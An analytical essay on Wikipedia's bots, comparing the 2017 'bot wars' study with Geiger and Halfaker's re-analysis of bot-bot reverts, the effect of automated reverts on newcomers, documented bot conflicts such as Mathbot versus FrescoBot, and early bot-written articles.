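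Central storage removed the reason for most of the earlier link reverts, because renaming an article no longer set off edits on dozens of other wikis. The yearly totals are harder to interpret. Bot-bot reverts in English articles rose from 13,512 in 2010 to the 2013 peak, which included the clean-up itself, and fell to 13,245 in 2016, some of which may still have been clean-up. The median time before one bot undid another's edit on the English edition grew from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016, which Geiger and Halfaker partly attribute to the removal of links that bots had added years earlier. On the Chinese edition, bot-bot reverts fell from 19,089 in 2013 to 196 in 2016.

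The bot policy now directs link bots to Wikidata, except for links that Wikidata cannot hold, such as a link to one section of an article. The bots may remove a link from an English article only if Wikidata already includes that link.

### Newcomers

The best-documented harm from automation on Wikipedia in this period was to new editors. Halfaker and colleagues sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. With help from Wikipedia volunteers, they rated each person's first edits without seeing the dates. They called a newcomer "desirable" if the person was trying to contribute, even unsuccessfully.

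Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of desirable newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. Over the same year, the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7% and did not recover. The proportion of newcomers who were desirable stayed fairly steady from 2006 onwards, so a decline in their quality cannot explain this.

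Automated tools accounted for none of the reverts of desirable newcomers in 2006 and 40% in 2010. Most of these tool-based reverts came from programs that help a person decide, such as Huggle, which lets its user accept or reject an edit with one click. When newcomers raised a revert on an article's discussion page, Huggle users replied 7% of the time, while people who reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. The major bots never replied because they weren't programmed to.

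It is less clear how much of the decline the reverts caused. Even if every newcomer with a reverted first edit had left for good, the rise in reverts alone would have lowered the share who stayed only from 25.6% to about 22%. Deleted articles and later reverts, which this calculation leaves out, may account for more of the decline. Tools can account for even less of that year's decline, since they were only beginning to reject desirable newcomers' edits.

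The evidence that reverts made with a tool do more damage than ordinary ones is also uneven. Halfaker and colleagues' estimates imply that using a tool lowered desirable newcomers' odds of staying by a further 88%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 99%. In their sample of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds, the reduction was 49%, with a much narrower interval, but that sample includes vandals, whom Wikipedia's editors would not want to keep.

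Approved bots can still cause this kind of harm. The policy allows a bot to remove vandalism unsupervised if the community accepts its rate of mistakes, and even a low rate can affect many people. If one in a hundred of ClueBot NG's reverts in 2012 had been wrong, it would have removed about 400 legitimate edits a month.

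## Whether Wikipedia's bots fought: the 2017 study and its re-analysis

Over Wikipedia's first ten years, the average bot on the English edition reverted, or undid, other bots' edits 105 times, while the average person reverted other people's edits three times. Tsvetkova and colleagues published these figures in February 2017 and concluded that bots built to collaborate can end up in "continuous disagreement". Nine months later, Geiger and Halfaker examined a larger set of reverts between bots and concluded that nearly all of them were ordinary maintenance. The two teams identified reverts in much the same way but interpreted them differently.

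### How the 2017 study found bots and reverts

Tsvetkova and colleagues used the full edit histories of 13 language editions, starting in January 2001 and ending between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the edition. The sample included the four largest editions and much smaller ones, such as Hebrew and Persian. They found identity reverts by comparing hashes of each article's full text.

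To identify the bots, the researchers collected every account name that contained some spelling of "bot" and added accounts that had official bot status, which gave them 6,627 candidates. If a candidate's user page linked to exactly one other account, they accepted the candidate as a bot and assumed the other account was its owner's. They checked the rest by hand. Most of those were people or vandals, which left 1,549 bots.

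They treated all bots with the same owner as one bot and left out all cases where a bot undid its own edit. This exclusion has a large effect on the count when several bots share a job, as the case of Xqbot and DarknessBot below shows.

### Three measures of a pair's reverts

For each pair of editors, *i* and *j*, Tsvetkova and colleagues put all the reverts between them in order of date. They plotted each pair as a line that starts at zero, rises by one whenever *i* reverts *j*, and falls by one whenever *j* reverts *i*. They then described the line with three numbers. If *r*ᵢ is the number of times *i* reverted *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the number of times *j* reverted *i*, then

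latency = the mean of log₁₀(Δ*t*), where Δ*t* is the number of seconds from one revert to the next

imbalance = |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ)

reciprocity = turning points / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ − 1)

A turning point is a place in a sequence of reverts where the next revert comes from the other editor. A sequence of five reverts can have up to four turning points.

| Order of reverts | Imbalance | Turning points | Reciprocity |
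| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *i, j, i, j, i* | (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| *i, i, i, i, i* | (5 − 0) / 5 = 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| *i, i, i, j, j* | (3 − 2) / 5 = 0.2 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The top row looks like a quarrel, and the middle row looks like one editor repeatedly correcting another. The bottom row has the same imbalance as the top row, but the reverting switched from one editor to the other only once, so imbalance alone cannot show whether two editors reverted each other back and forth.

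Latency is calculated with logarithms because the gaps range from seconds to years. In base-10 logarithms of seconds, two minutes is about 2.1 and a month is about 6.4. Averaging the logarithms gives short gaps a lot of weight. If a pair has one gap of 100 seconds and another of a million seconds (nearly 12 days), the logarithms are 2 and 6. Their mean is 4, which corresponds to 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. The ordinary average would be almost six days.

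None of the formulas accounts for which article was edited. Suppose bot *i* undoes one of bot *j*'s edits to the article on Estonia, and a month later *j* undoes one of *i*'s edits to the article on Niels Bohr. This counts as a turning point, and the pair gets a reciprocity of 1, even though neither bot has restored anything the other removed.

### What the measures showed

The average number of bot-bot reverts per bot varied widely between editions, from 24 in German to 105 in English and 185 in Portuguese. Tsvetkova and colleagues pointed out that the gap between German and Portuguese disappears after adjusting for how much the bots edited. Bots also made far more edits than people did. A smaller share of bots' edits than of people's were reverts, and a smaller share were undone by other editors. As the researchers acknowledged, the figure of 105 against 3 therefore does not show that bots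 were more quarrelsome than people.

Bots did behave differently from people over time. They typically left about a month between reverts, and some pairs of bots kept reverting each other for years. To compare the patterns, Tsvetkova and colleagues took all pairs with more than five reverts and used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts cases by similarity into a number of groups chosen by the researcher, in this case four. The shares for the English edition were as follows.

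| Type of sequence | Pairs of bots | Pairs of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast and unbalanced | 20% | 43% |
| Slow and unbalanced | 28% | 14% |
| Somewhat balanced | 40% | 19% |
| Well balanced | 12% | 23% |

The researchers concluded that reverts between bots go back and forth more than reverts between people. The data support this in all 13 editions if the two balanced groups are combined, with a share of 52% for bots and 42% for people in English, and 77% and 30% in Czech. The result is less consistent for the well-balanced group alone, which comes closest to a continuing exchange. Pairs of people had the larger share of that group in English, French, German and Persian. Much of the difference between bots and people therefore comes from the "somewhat balanced" group.

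That matters more because the groups were not clearly separate. One standard test favoured four groups, while another indicated that the data did not divide well into groups at all. Tsvetkova and colleagues reported this and said that they used the groups only to compare bots with people and one language edition with another.

The researchers attributed the reverts to a lack of coordination. Individual volunteers create and run the bots, and the researchers saw no formal mechanism for owners to coordinate with each other. Most of the apparent disagreement was between bots that maintained interwiki links, and the researchers suggested that language editions had slightly different naming rules. The same few bots, including Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, were among the most active reverters in every edition. Bots also tended to revert each other on the same articles across editions,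 including those on Pervez Musharraf, Uzbekistan, Estonia, the Arabic language and Arnold Schwarzenegger. People fought mostly over articles about local subjects, which differed from one edition to the next.

A simpler explanation for the recurring articles is that renaming an article in one language set off link edits in all the others. The same subjects would then appear near the top in every edition even if all the bots followed identical rules. The researchers were surprised that exchanges between bots were more balanced in small editions, which had fewer bots to coordinate. Renaming may explain this too, because much of the bots' link work in those editions came from articles renamed in other languages.

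Tsvetkova and colleagues also qualified their claim by noting that reverts were a small proportion of what bots did. They believed the conflict had ended by the time they published, because Wikidata had taken over the interwiki links in 2013. Neither point featured much in the publicity.

### Xqbot and DarknessBot

The best-known pair of bots was Xqbot and DarknessBot. According to the Guardian's *Study reveals bot-on-bot editing wars raging on Wikipedia's pages* (2017), they fought over 3,629 articles between 2009 and 2010. Xqbot undid more than 2,000 of DarknessBot's edits, and DarknessBot undid more than 1,700 of Xqbot's. Popular Science reported in *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* that pairs of bots had spent years doing and undoing the same changes. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, also lists the case as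 *Incident 7*, describing bots that were meant to remove vandalism and fell into endless loops of correcting each other.

The Guardian's own figures do not fit that description. They add up to about 3,700 reverts on 3,629 articles. Since each article must have had at least one revert, only about 70 were repeats, or perhaps a few hundred if "more than 2,000" and "more than 1,700" were rounded down. On the great majority of the articles, one bot reverted the other only once.

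The pair still look like evenly matched opponents by the 2017 study's measures. With 2,000 reverts in one direction and 1,700 in the other, their imbalance is 300 / 3,700, or about 0.08, which is lower than in the example of two editors taking strict turns.

Geiger and Halfaker found that both bots were repairing double redirects in these edits, not removing vandalism. One example is the page that forwards to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. Their paper gives two dates for DarknessBot's edit to that page, 15 September 2009 in the text and 15 November 2009 in a table. September is almost certainly correct, because the text also places the renaming that prompted the edit "almost exactly seven months" after Xqbot's edit on 15 February.

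The model of two bots on one page covers this case with a small change. Let *w* be the article's current title, which people control, and let *s* be the text of the forwarding page. Both bots apply the same rule, which turns *s* into *f*(*s*, *w*).

If people change *w* and later change it back, *s* also returns to its earlier text, which counts as a revert. But after each repair *f*(*s*, *w*) = *s*, so neither bot edits again until a person changes the title. The date bots described earlier, by contrast, keep editing even if nobody else changes the page.

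The number of such reverts a researcher finds depends on how many bots share the work. If *k* bots are equally likely to make each repair, the chance that a different bot makes the second one is 1 − 1/*k*. With one bot the chance is zero, since it can only revert itself, and Tsvetkova and colleagues excluded self-reverts. With two bots it is 50%, and with ten it is 90%. The number of apparent fights therefore grows as more volunteers run bots to do the job, even when people rename the same articles and the pages go through the same versions.

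Renamings also produce reverts in batches, since many pages can forward to one article. If one renaming leads DarknessBot to undo 25 of Xqbot's edits, and a later one leads Xqbot to undo 25 of DarknessBot's, the pair has 50 reverts and an imbalance of zero because of two decisions by people. Its reciprocity is only 1/49, or about 0.02, though, which would suggest that the bots were not taking turns.

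### The re-analysis

Geiger and Halfaker had both been Wikipedia volunteers for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit organisation that hosts the site. Their involvement helped them work out what a particular edit was for, but it also gave them a reason to want Wikipedia's bots to look well run, so it matters that they published their data and code for others to check.

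The data that Tsvetkova and colleagues released lacked details the new analysis needed, such as edit summaries, so Geiger and Halfaker built their own dataset from seven editions (English, German, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese and French) and extended it to the end of 2016. They identified 6,522 bot accounts from official records of bot status and from lists that Wikipedians keep in 154 languages. This let them include bots such as ArticleGrinder, which a search for names containing "bot" would miss.

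The re-analysis found 924,945 bot-bot reverts, of which 561,936 were in articles. Many of the others were on pages that work like to-do lists. One page, where bots report suspected vandals to administrators, accounted for 54,946. Once an administrator has dealt with a report, another bot deletes it, which often returns the page to an earlier version. Within articles, bot-bot reverts made up between 0.5% and 1% of bots' edits in every language edition studied.

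Geiger and Halfaker first measured how long each edit had lasted before another bot undid it. The median was 62 days across the seven editions, 13 days in Japanese and 138 in English. The one-month gap in the 2017 study is a latency, the time from one revert to the next between the same two bots, so the two figures do not conflict. A long delay makes it more likely that the old edit had become out of date, but it is weak evidence by itself. A date bot that runs every 30 days also undoes month-old edits, even though it is in a real conflict with another bot.

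Their other measure is more informative. They counted how often the same two bots reverted each other on the same article.

| Reverts between the same two bots on one article | Bot-bot reverts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 528,104 | 94.0% |
| Two | 25,528 | 4.5% |
| More than two | 8,304 | 1.5% |

So in about 94% of cases, the bot that was reverted never reverted the other bot on that article. This is compatible with the finding that bots reciprocate more than people do, because Tsvetkova and colleagues pooled each pair's reverts from all articles. Two bots that took turns reverting each other while repairing thousands of different pages could score high on reciprocity, even if neither ever reverted the other back on the same page.

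The new count can also miss conflicts when several bots share a rule, as the link bots did, because one bot can respond when another's edit is undone. If bot B undoes an edit by A1, and A2 then restores it, no pair of bots appears twice even though the page has gone back and forth. To rule out such conflicts, Geiger and Halfaker needed to know what the edits were about.

### Sorting the reverts by their edit summaries

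Wikipedia's rules helped, because bots on the English edition must leave an informative summary with each edit. Geiger and Halfaker looked for wording that bots often used, examined some of the edits that used it, and wrote a text pattern to match all similar summaries. They then compared a random sample of the matches with the changes to the pages, corrected the pattern if necessary, and repeated the process on the remaining summaries, which produced more than 60 patterns in total.

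A link to another language edition in the edit summary, for example, usually meant that the bot was updating interwiki links. The checks showed that some bots linked to their own edition for unrelated reasons, so the researchers excluded those links. Summaries with the word "per" and the name of a discussion page usually meant that a bot was carrying out a community decision. For the final check, the researchers drew 1% of the reverts in each large category and 100 from each smaller one, separately for each language, and published the samples.

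Their results for English articles were as follows.

| Work described in the summary | Share of bot-bot reverts |
| --- | --- |
| Interwiki links | 49.4% |
| Double redirects | 45.2% |
| Notices and categories | 2.4% |
| Other routine work | 0.2% |
| Conflicts that the researchers had identified | 1.4% |
| Summary contains "revert" | 0.4% |
| Unclassified | 1.1% |

In the other six editions, link work dominated even more, with shares between 79% in Spanish and 96% in German.

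Geiger and Halfaker made two estimates of the amount of conflict. For the higher one, they counted every identified conflict, every revert with "revert" in its summary and every revert they could not classify. These made up 3.5% of bot-bot reverts in articles, which they rounded up to "no more than 4%". For the lower one, they kept only the reverts from this group that came within 180 days and involved two bots that had reverted each other more than once on the page. This left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

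Bot-bot reverts were at most 1% of bots' article edits, so the lower estimate implies that a bot took part in such a conflict about once every 20,000 to 40,000 edits.

### How firm the estimates are

The 4% is an average across editions. In the Spanish edition, the same three categories add up to 6.3%, mostly because 4.7% of the reverts remained unclassified. The researchers knew the English edition best and acknowledged that they could not examine the others as closely.

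A more basic problem is that the operator writes the edit summary in advance, so it stays the same even if the bot malfunctions. In one case, a bot deleted references under a summary that said it was rescuing them. Summaries about interwiki links also give only the subject of the edit. If two bots linked the same English article to different Spanish ones, both sets of edits would be labeled as routine link work, and a count based on the summaries would miss the conflict. Tsvetkova and colleagues had suspected roughly this kind of disagreement when they pointed to different naming rules.

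The tables in the re-analysis show how much the lower estimate depends on the summaries. Before the researchers removed routine work, 30,642 reverts met the conditions for that estimate: they came within 180 days, and the same two bots had clashed more than once on the page. Of these, 16,499 concerned interwiki links and 10,388 concerned double redirects. Counting all 30,642 as conflict, whatever their summaries, raises the share from 0.5% to 5.5%.

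The exact figure therefore varies by a factor of about ten depending on how far one trusts the summaries, but the main conclusion depends on them much less. Even the count of conflicts that ignores the summaries excludes more than 94% of the reverts, although it cannot detect conflicts in which several bots with the same rule took turns.

The choice of period had only a limited effect on the share of real conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker found. The original study ended around 2010, while theirs included 2013, the year of the Addbot clean-up. Of the 244,793 bot-bot reverts in English articles, 99,694 occurred in 2013, and so many harmless reverts could have lowered the share of real conflicts. But even if every English revert in the three suspicious categories came from other years, these would make up less than 5% of the reverts outside 2013.

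A smaller uncertainty is whether the two studies used the same rule for reverts that removed several edits at once. Tsvetkova and colleagues counted the editor who made the earliest removed edit as the one reverted. Geiger and Halfaker said they followed the same method but described it as choosing the editor who made the latest. If their program did what they described, a bot's revert of one edit by a bot and one by a person could count as bot-bot in one study and not in the other.

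### A follow-up on four bots

*Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?* (2021) is a study of four active bots on the English edition by Newcomb and Mangane, two undergraduates in a summer research programme at the University of Minnesota. They used edits from the first three weeks of January 2019 and counted only reverts made within 24 hours. They found malfunctions but no conflict between bots.

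Two of the bots, AvicBot and Cyberbot I, mostly reverted themselves. AvicBot maintained lists of pages, and if a page was added to a list and later removed, the list could return to an earlier version. Newcomb and Mangane sampled 20 of Cyberbot I's self-reverts and found that 18 were on a page where the bot kept a running count of votes. It updated the page by deleting its own text and putting it back.

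People had reverted RonBot 429 times. In a sample of 20 of these cases, 18 seemed to result from a fault that made the bot label American football players as having no declared position, although most of the articles already gave one. In 93% of the cases where people undid AnomieBOT's edits to articles, they undid a person's edit at the same time. Typically, somebody added poor material, AnomieBOT tidied the references in it, and another editor then removed everything.

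This is useful evidence about how reverts arise, but it hardly tests the 2017 study's claim. Most of the reverts involved only one bot, or a bot and a person. The 24-hour limit also excluded most bot-bot reverts, since bots on the English edition typically took several months to revert each other. A slow conflict like that of the date bots could have continued throughout the three weeks and barely shown in the data.

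### What the authors of the 2017 study have said since

In a June 2017 interview, before the re-analysis appeared, Yasseri said the antagonism between the bots was surprising because they followed the same rules and had the same goal (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017, *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*). Floridi argued more broadly that even good mechanisms do not ensure a good outcome without rules that promote collaboration. That is reasonable, but Wikipedia is an odd example because the English edition already had its approvals group, and Xqbot and DarknessBot did work that the community wanted done.

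Tsvetkova and Yasseri later accepted much of the criticism. In *Human-machine social systems* (2024), a review of research on groups of people and machines, they and their colleagues cited the re-analysis and wrote that back-and-forth reverts between bots "rarely indicate direct opinion conflict". They attributed most of these reverts to routine maintenance or disputes between the bots' owners. They also presented Wikipedia as proof that a community can successfully govern bots that many people develop independently. They kept the finding that exchanges between bots are more balanced than those between people.

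Yasseri's later writing is closer to the original claim. Yasseri (2025), in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration*, repeats that pairs of bots reverted each other for years without people noticing or stepping in, and attributes bot-bot reverts mainly to differing guidelines. The chapter does not cite the re-analysis. Yasseri reports that other bots reverted about 2% of bot edits in some editions, at least twice the rate that Geiger and Halfaker found, though the editions and years differ. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (October 2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, again use Wikipedia's bots to illustrate "persistent conflicts" between software agents, citing the 2017 study.

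The claim about detection is partly true, since at least one real conflict between two Wikipedia bots lasted more than two years before anyone noticed it. But most of the pairs that reverted each other for years needed no correction, because people had renamed the articles and the bots were updating the links and redirects to match.

The 2017 study's description of bot behaviour has held up better than its interpretation. Bots with different owners did undo one another's edits in large numbers, more slowly than people and for much longer. Bot-bot reverts also rose up to 2010 in both datasets. The number would have risen even if the bots had worked perfectly, because a growing encyclopedia has more titles to change and more links to update, but Tsvetkova and colleagues took the rise as a sign that bots were not becoming more efficient.

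### What a log of reverts can show

A page can return to an earlier state because two programs have incompatible rules, because circumstances changed and then changed back, or because one program repaired another's mistake. A log of reversals therefore does not show that the programs disagreed.

Even a count of repeated reverts by the same two bots on the same page can include routine work. If administrators lock an article ten times, the bots that add and remove lock notices can produce a long series of alternating edits while both work as intended. The timing of the edits can help identify the cause, because Geiger and Halfaker found that the removals cluster at 7 and 30 days, the most common lengths of a lock.

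A better test is whether the bots would have kept reverting each other if nothing else had changed. The date bots would have, while the redirect bots and the notice bots would have stopped after one edit each. To apply the test, researchers have to match each revert with events outside the page, such as a renaming, a lock or a community decision. They can do this on Wikipedia because it keeps public records of all three. On a platform that publishes only the edits, an outsider could count the reverts accurately but could not tell whether the bots were in conflict or sharing routine maintenance.

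Conflicts can also occur without showing up as reverts. Fingerprints miss partial reverts, and when two operators argue over what a bot should do before either of them runs it, the dispute doesn't appear in any article's edit history.

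## The real conflicts between Wikipedia bots and how each ended

Some Wikipedia bots did conflict, because people had given them incompatible rules or instructions for the same page. Geiger and Halfaker reconstructed four such conflicts on the English edition from page histories and the talk pages where editors discuss each other's work. Two arose because the bots had opposing tasks, one because an administrator forgot to update an instruction, and one because of a bug.

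### Mathbot and FrescoBot

Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics. When someone put an article into one of several mathematics categories, Mathbot's daily update added a link to that article in the right list. A Wikipedia link can have display text that differs from its target, so a link to the article on Xenocrates can appear as "see the Xenocrates article". Mathbot wrote out both the target and the display text even when they were identical. FrescoBot, which corrected link syntax, treated the duplicate text as a mistake and removed it.

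FrescoBot ran every month or two and shortened the links, and Mathbot restored the longer form at its next daily update. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Geiger and Halfaker report a total of 41 reverts in one passage, but in another they report 41 by each bot, as the highest number on any one page. A total of 41 fits the bots' schedules better, since it implies that FrescoBot visited about every six weeks, while 41 by each bot would require a visit every three weeks.

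The two bots behaved almost exactly like the date bots described earlier. FrescoBot's version was online for at most one day in every 45. Both kinds of link look the same on the finished page, and more than two years passed before anyone noticed. The owner fixed the program after somebody raised the matter on a talk page. Making Mathbot write shorter links or making FrescoBot skip the 54 lists would have been enough to end the conflict.

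### Mathbot and the disambiguation bots

A more serious dispute concerned the same lists. Mathbot also linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which help readers choose between articles with similar names. Members of WikiProject Mathematics, volunteers who maintain mathematics articles, used the lists as an index to coordinate their work and wanted these entries included. But Wikipedia's guidelines discourage such links, and several bots run by members of WikiProject Disambiguation replaced them. Mathbot put the old links back at its next update.

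A member of the disambiguation group noticed and wrote to Mathbot's owner, who insisted that the index was useful and asked the other owners to make an exception for it. They answered that a working list for one group of volunteers did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles. The argument moved to the mathematics group's talk page and then to a separate discussion with an informal vote, which the participants advertised widely to bring in outsiders. Dozens of people took part, and the dispute became personal for some of them.

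After two months and 17,500 words of discussion, the two sides agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the lists among Wikipedia's articles and keep separate lists in the mathematics group's own area. Each side got its own version because no single version could have satisfied both. Mathbot's later behaviour is consistent with this agreement. In October 2022, its public Wikipedia log, *User:Mathbot/Changes to mathlists*, recorded the removal of entries such as "1.96" because they were redirects.

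### Task, process and relationship conflict

Task conflict (over what to do) and process conflict (over how to do it) are categories from a scheme that Hinds and Bailey developed for teams of people. Geiger and Halfaker also use the scheme's third category, relationship conflict (over how people treat one another).

Copyrighted images, for example, need a written justification before they can appear in an article. If one bot owner wants to remove images that lack a properly formatted justification and another wants to keep them, they have a task conflict. If both want to remove such images but disagree about what counts as proper formatting, they have a process conflict. If one owner gets angry and writes a bot to undo everything the other has done, they have a relationship conflict.

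The disambiguation dispute began over the task, moved on to the process and ended up partly personal. The scheme fits the case of Mathbot and FrescoBot less well. Geiger and Halfaker call it a task conflict because the bots had opposing tasks, but they also report that the owners had no fundamental disagreement. If the label is meant to describe what the owners wanted, the case looks more like a trivial process conflict.

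The choice of label matters because different clashes need different fixes. One message and a code change can settle a clash between two bots whose owners agree. If the owners want different things, changing the code only decides who wins, so somebody has to resolve the disagreement first, which took two months in the case of Mathbot's redirects.

### RussBot and Cydebot

Cydebot carried out the community's decisions about categories, the headings that group articles by subject. Administrators entered the decisions on a working list, which the bot processed once an hour, according to Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/Cydebot 4* (2008). When editors filed articles under a category whose page redirected to another category, RussBot moved the articles to that other category.

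On 20 August 2009, editors decided to rename the category "Super NES games" to use the console's full name, Super Nintendo Entertainment System. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the articles to the new category but forgot to remove a redirect from that category to the old one. RussBot followed the redirect and moved all the articles back, and Cydebot soon moved them again.

RussBot's owner, who was watching the bot closely, found the cause and removed the redirect in August. The owner also recommended a change to Cydebot to prevent a repetition. But the two bots clashed again in October 2009, over categories for Welsh nationalism and Welsh self-government, because an administrator had again not checked the destination for a redirect. An automatic check of the destination before each move would have prevented both clashes.

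Geiger and Halfaker classify this case inconsistently. They describe it among the reverts that were not conflicts, count it as a bot fight, and later call it a process conflict. Their uncertainty is understandable, because both programs worked correctly and both owners wanted the articles in whichever category the community had chosen. The contradiction was between an outdated instruction on one page and a current instruction on another.

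### AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II

Many references on Wikipedia cite web pages that no longer exist. Cyberbot II added links to copies saved by the Internet Archive, and AnomieBOT repaired broken references. The two jobs complement each other, but in July 2016 a bug made Cyberbot II delete part of some references instead of adding an archive link. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and Cyberbot II then damaged references again.

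The bots reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. The article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic" had 41 reverts in four days, the one on the songwriter Rico Love had 35, and the one on the broadcaster Dougie Vipond had 31. Cyberbot II's edits carried the summary "Rescuing 1 sources", so to anyone skimming the history, one bot would have seemed to be rescuing references while another tidied them. Several Wikipedians noticed the problem and told Cyberbot II's owner, who quickly switched the bot off, fixed the bug, restarted it and posted a short explanation.

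AnomieBOT's reverts probably helped expose the fault. Without them, Cyberbot II might have damaged each reference only once, in an edit with a reassuring summary.

Wikipedia's three-revert rule would not have helped much. Each bot made about five reverts a day on the worst page, so both exceeded the limit. But AnomieBOT made the first revert, undoing an edit by Cyberbot II, so at a steady pace AnomieBOT would have reached its fourth revert first. An administrator who enforced the rule mechanically would have blocked AnomieBOT, the bot that was repairing the article.

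Geiger and Halfaker also count a few smaller conflicts. CommonsDelinker and ImageRemovalBot reverted each other over images in articles. Another bot malfunctioned and made many unnecessary requests for infoboxes, the fact panels beside many articles. It had already been temporarily blocked when a second bot undid its work.

### How long the conflicts lasted

| Bots | Cause | Duration | Who noticed | What ended it |
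| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathbot and FrescoBot | Opposed rules for writing links | 30 months | An editor | A change to one program |
| Mathbot and the disambiguation bots | Owners wanted different lists | Two months of debate | A member of the disambiguation group | Separate lists |
| RussBot and Cydebot | An outdated redirect | Short, but it recurred | RussBot's owner | Removal of the redirect |
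| AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II | A bug | Four days on the worst page | Several editors | A bug fix |

Mathbot and FrescoBot took more than 200 times as long as AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II to reach 41 reverts. It is a coincidence that both disputes stopped at the same number, but detection should depend more on the number of reverts than on elapsed time, because each revert gives the people who watch a page another chance to notice. If the chance of someone noticing any one revert is 2.5%, it takes an average of 40 reverts (1/0.025) before somebody does, however far apart they are. That takes four days at ten reverts a day, or two and a half years at 16 a year.

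In reality, the chance of someone noticing must have differed between the two cases. Readers can see a damaged reference but not redundant display text. Cyberbot II was also active on 15 pages at once, which gave people nearly ten times as many chances to notice. Still, a slow conflict can go undetected for years even if people look at the page regularly. This did no harm when the bots disagreed about link syntax. If they had disagreed about a mathematician's date of birth and Mathbot's version had been wrong, readers would have seen the wrong date for almost the whole 30 months.

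Slow conflicts are also hard to pick out in the data. In the conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker identified, bots most often undid each other's edits within minutes to a day, which suggests that real fights are fast. But about half the reverts in the 30-month dispute between Mathbot and FrescoBot also look fast by this measure, because Mathbot always undid FrescoBot's changes within a day and only FrescoBot was slow.

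### Bots and their owners

Geiger and Halfaker argue that researchers should study a bot together with its owner rather than as an independent actor. Many owners name their bots after themselves, as Cyde did with Cydebot and Xqt with Xqbot. They also do work that the bots cannot, such as arguing for the bots' approval, answering complaints, fixing bugs and talking to the owners of similar bots.

The way the four conflicts ended supports this argument. None of the bots stopped by itself or changed its own rule, and in every case people had to find the problem and agree on a fix. Someone who studied only the programs would have predicted that Mathbot and FrescoBot would still be reverting each other today.

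The argument is less useful for explaining how conflicts begin. The owners of Mathbot and FrescoBot had no quarrel in 2010, so interviewing them would not have revealed the problem, which could be found only by comparing the two programs' rules. The same is true of AnomieBOT and Cyberbot II, whose owners agreed completely about what their bots should do. Geiger and Halfaker partly depart from their own advice here, since they describe a "task conflict between the two bots" even though the owners had no conflict.

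In the conflict between RussBot and Cydebot, the person who made the mistake owned neither bot. Cydebot acted on instructions from many administrators, so its owner often knew nothing about a particular edit. One editor complained in October 2009 that it was practically impossible to find out who had told the bot to delete a category. A researcher explaining how such a conflict starts has to consider everyone who can give the bot instructions, and a platform that wants to stop one quickly needs to record who gave each instruction.

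### Why the conflicts had already ended

Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found. They therefore suggest judging a community by how it settles conflicts between bots rather than by whether any occur. This is sensible, since nobody can foresee every clash between thousands of programs, but the finding is weaker evidence than it seems that Wikipedians are good at detecting conflicts.

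One reason is that a conflict is easier to recognise after people have discussed it. The researchers used talk pages to work out what had happened, and a dispute that nobody noticed leaves no discussion to read. Such a dispute could also end without a solution, for example if one owner lost interest and switched a bot off. Of the reverts the researchers could not classify, 962 met the conditions for their lower estimate of conflict. Some of these may belong to conflicts that no one noticed.

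The finding also rests almost entirely on the English edition. Identified conflicts made up 1.4% of bot-bot reverts in English articles and at most 0.03% in each of the other six editions. Some of that gap may be real, but the researchers thought they had probably missed conflicts.

Even on the English edition, a conflict could be solved quickly only if somebody was watching. RussBot's owner was, but nobody was watching FrescoBot. The page history also had to be public, so that an ordinary editor could see two bots alternating edits, and that editor had to be able to find someone with the power to change or stop a bot.

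Someone other than a bot's owner could also end a conflict. An administrator once restored a category that Cydebot had deleted on a mistaken instruction, and another editor began putting the articles back into it. Cydebot deleted the category again and reversed the editor's work, so the administrator blocked the bot. A block works even when the owner is away, but it also stops the bot's useful work.

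A reply from the owner doesn't guarantee a repair either. In *Corrupted a reference with two links*, a report on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikimedia's developers track software faults, an editor complained that a bot had wrongly treated two different web addresses as the same source. The editor added that the owner should be more careful when trying to make the bot "smart". The owner objected to the tone and pointed to the time they had put into the project. The report was closed as "declined".

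## Articles written by bots and errors that pass from one database to another, 2002 to 2026

Most of the bots described so far changed pages that people had written. Some bots write whole articles, which other programs then copy, so a mistake can spread through several databases without anyone reverting an edit.

Such a bot fills the blanks in a prepared sentence with values from a database row. Phiddian (2025), in *Wikipedia's largest non-English version was created by a bot*, gives the example "The X is a Y that belongs to the Z family". With the values lion, mammal and cat, this becomes the first sentence of an article on lions. If the row had "fish" instead of "mammal", the sentence would be false but just as fluent.

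Missing values also cause mistakes. Suppose somebody compiling a database of mountain heights entered 0 for every unknown height. A bot that omits a sentence when the value for it is blank will still write that these mountains are at sea level, because it reads the 0 as a height.

### From Rambot to Lsjbot

In October 2002, Derek Ramsey's bot, Rambot, created Wikipedia articles on American towns by filling a template with data from US census tables. Wikipedia's history of its bots counts about 30,000 articles in nine days. Wikipedia's *Bot-created articles* puts the total at 33,000 and reports an error in about 2,000 of them, roughly 6%. A faulty template or column repeats the same mistake in every article that uses it, unlike the scattered mistakes a person would make. Such a mistake is easy to fix in bulk if somebody notices it before other sites copy the articles.

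The English edition later tightened its bot policy, which has ruled out most automatic article writing since 2010, according to Wilson (2020), in *The World’s Second Largest Wikipedia Is Written Almost Entirely by One Bot*. Some smaller editions let bots write articles on a large scale. In late 2006 and 2007, bots added about 10,000 articles on French municipalities to the edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines.

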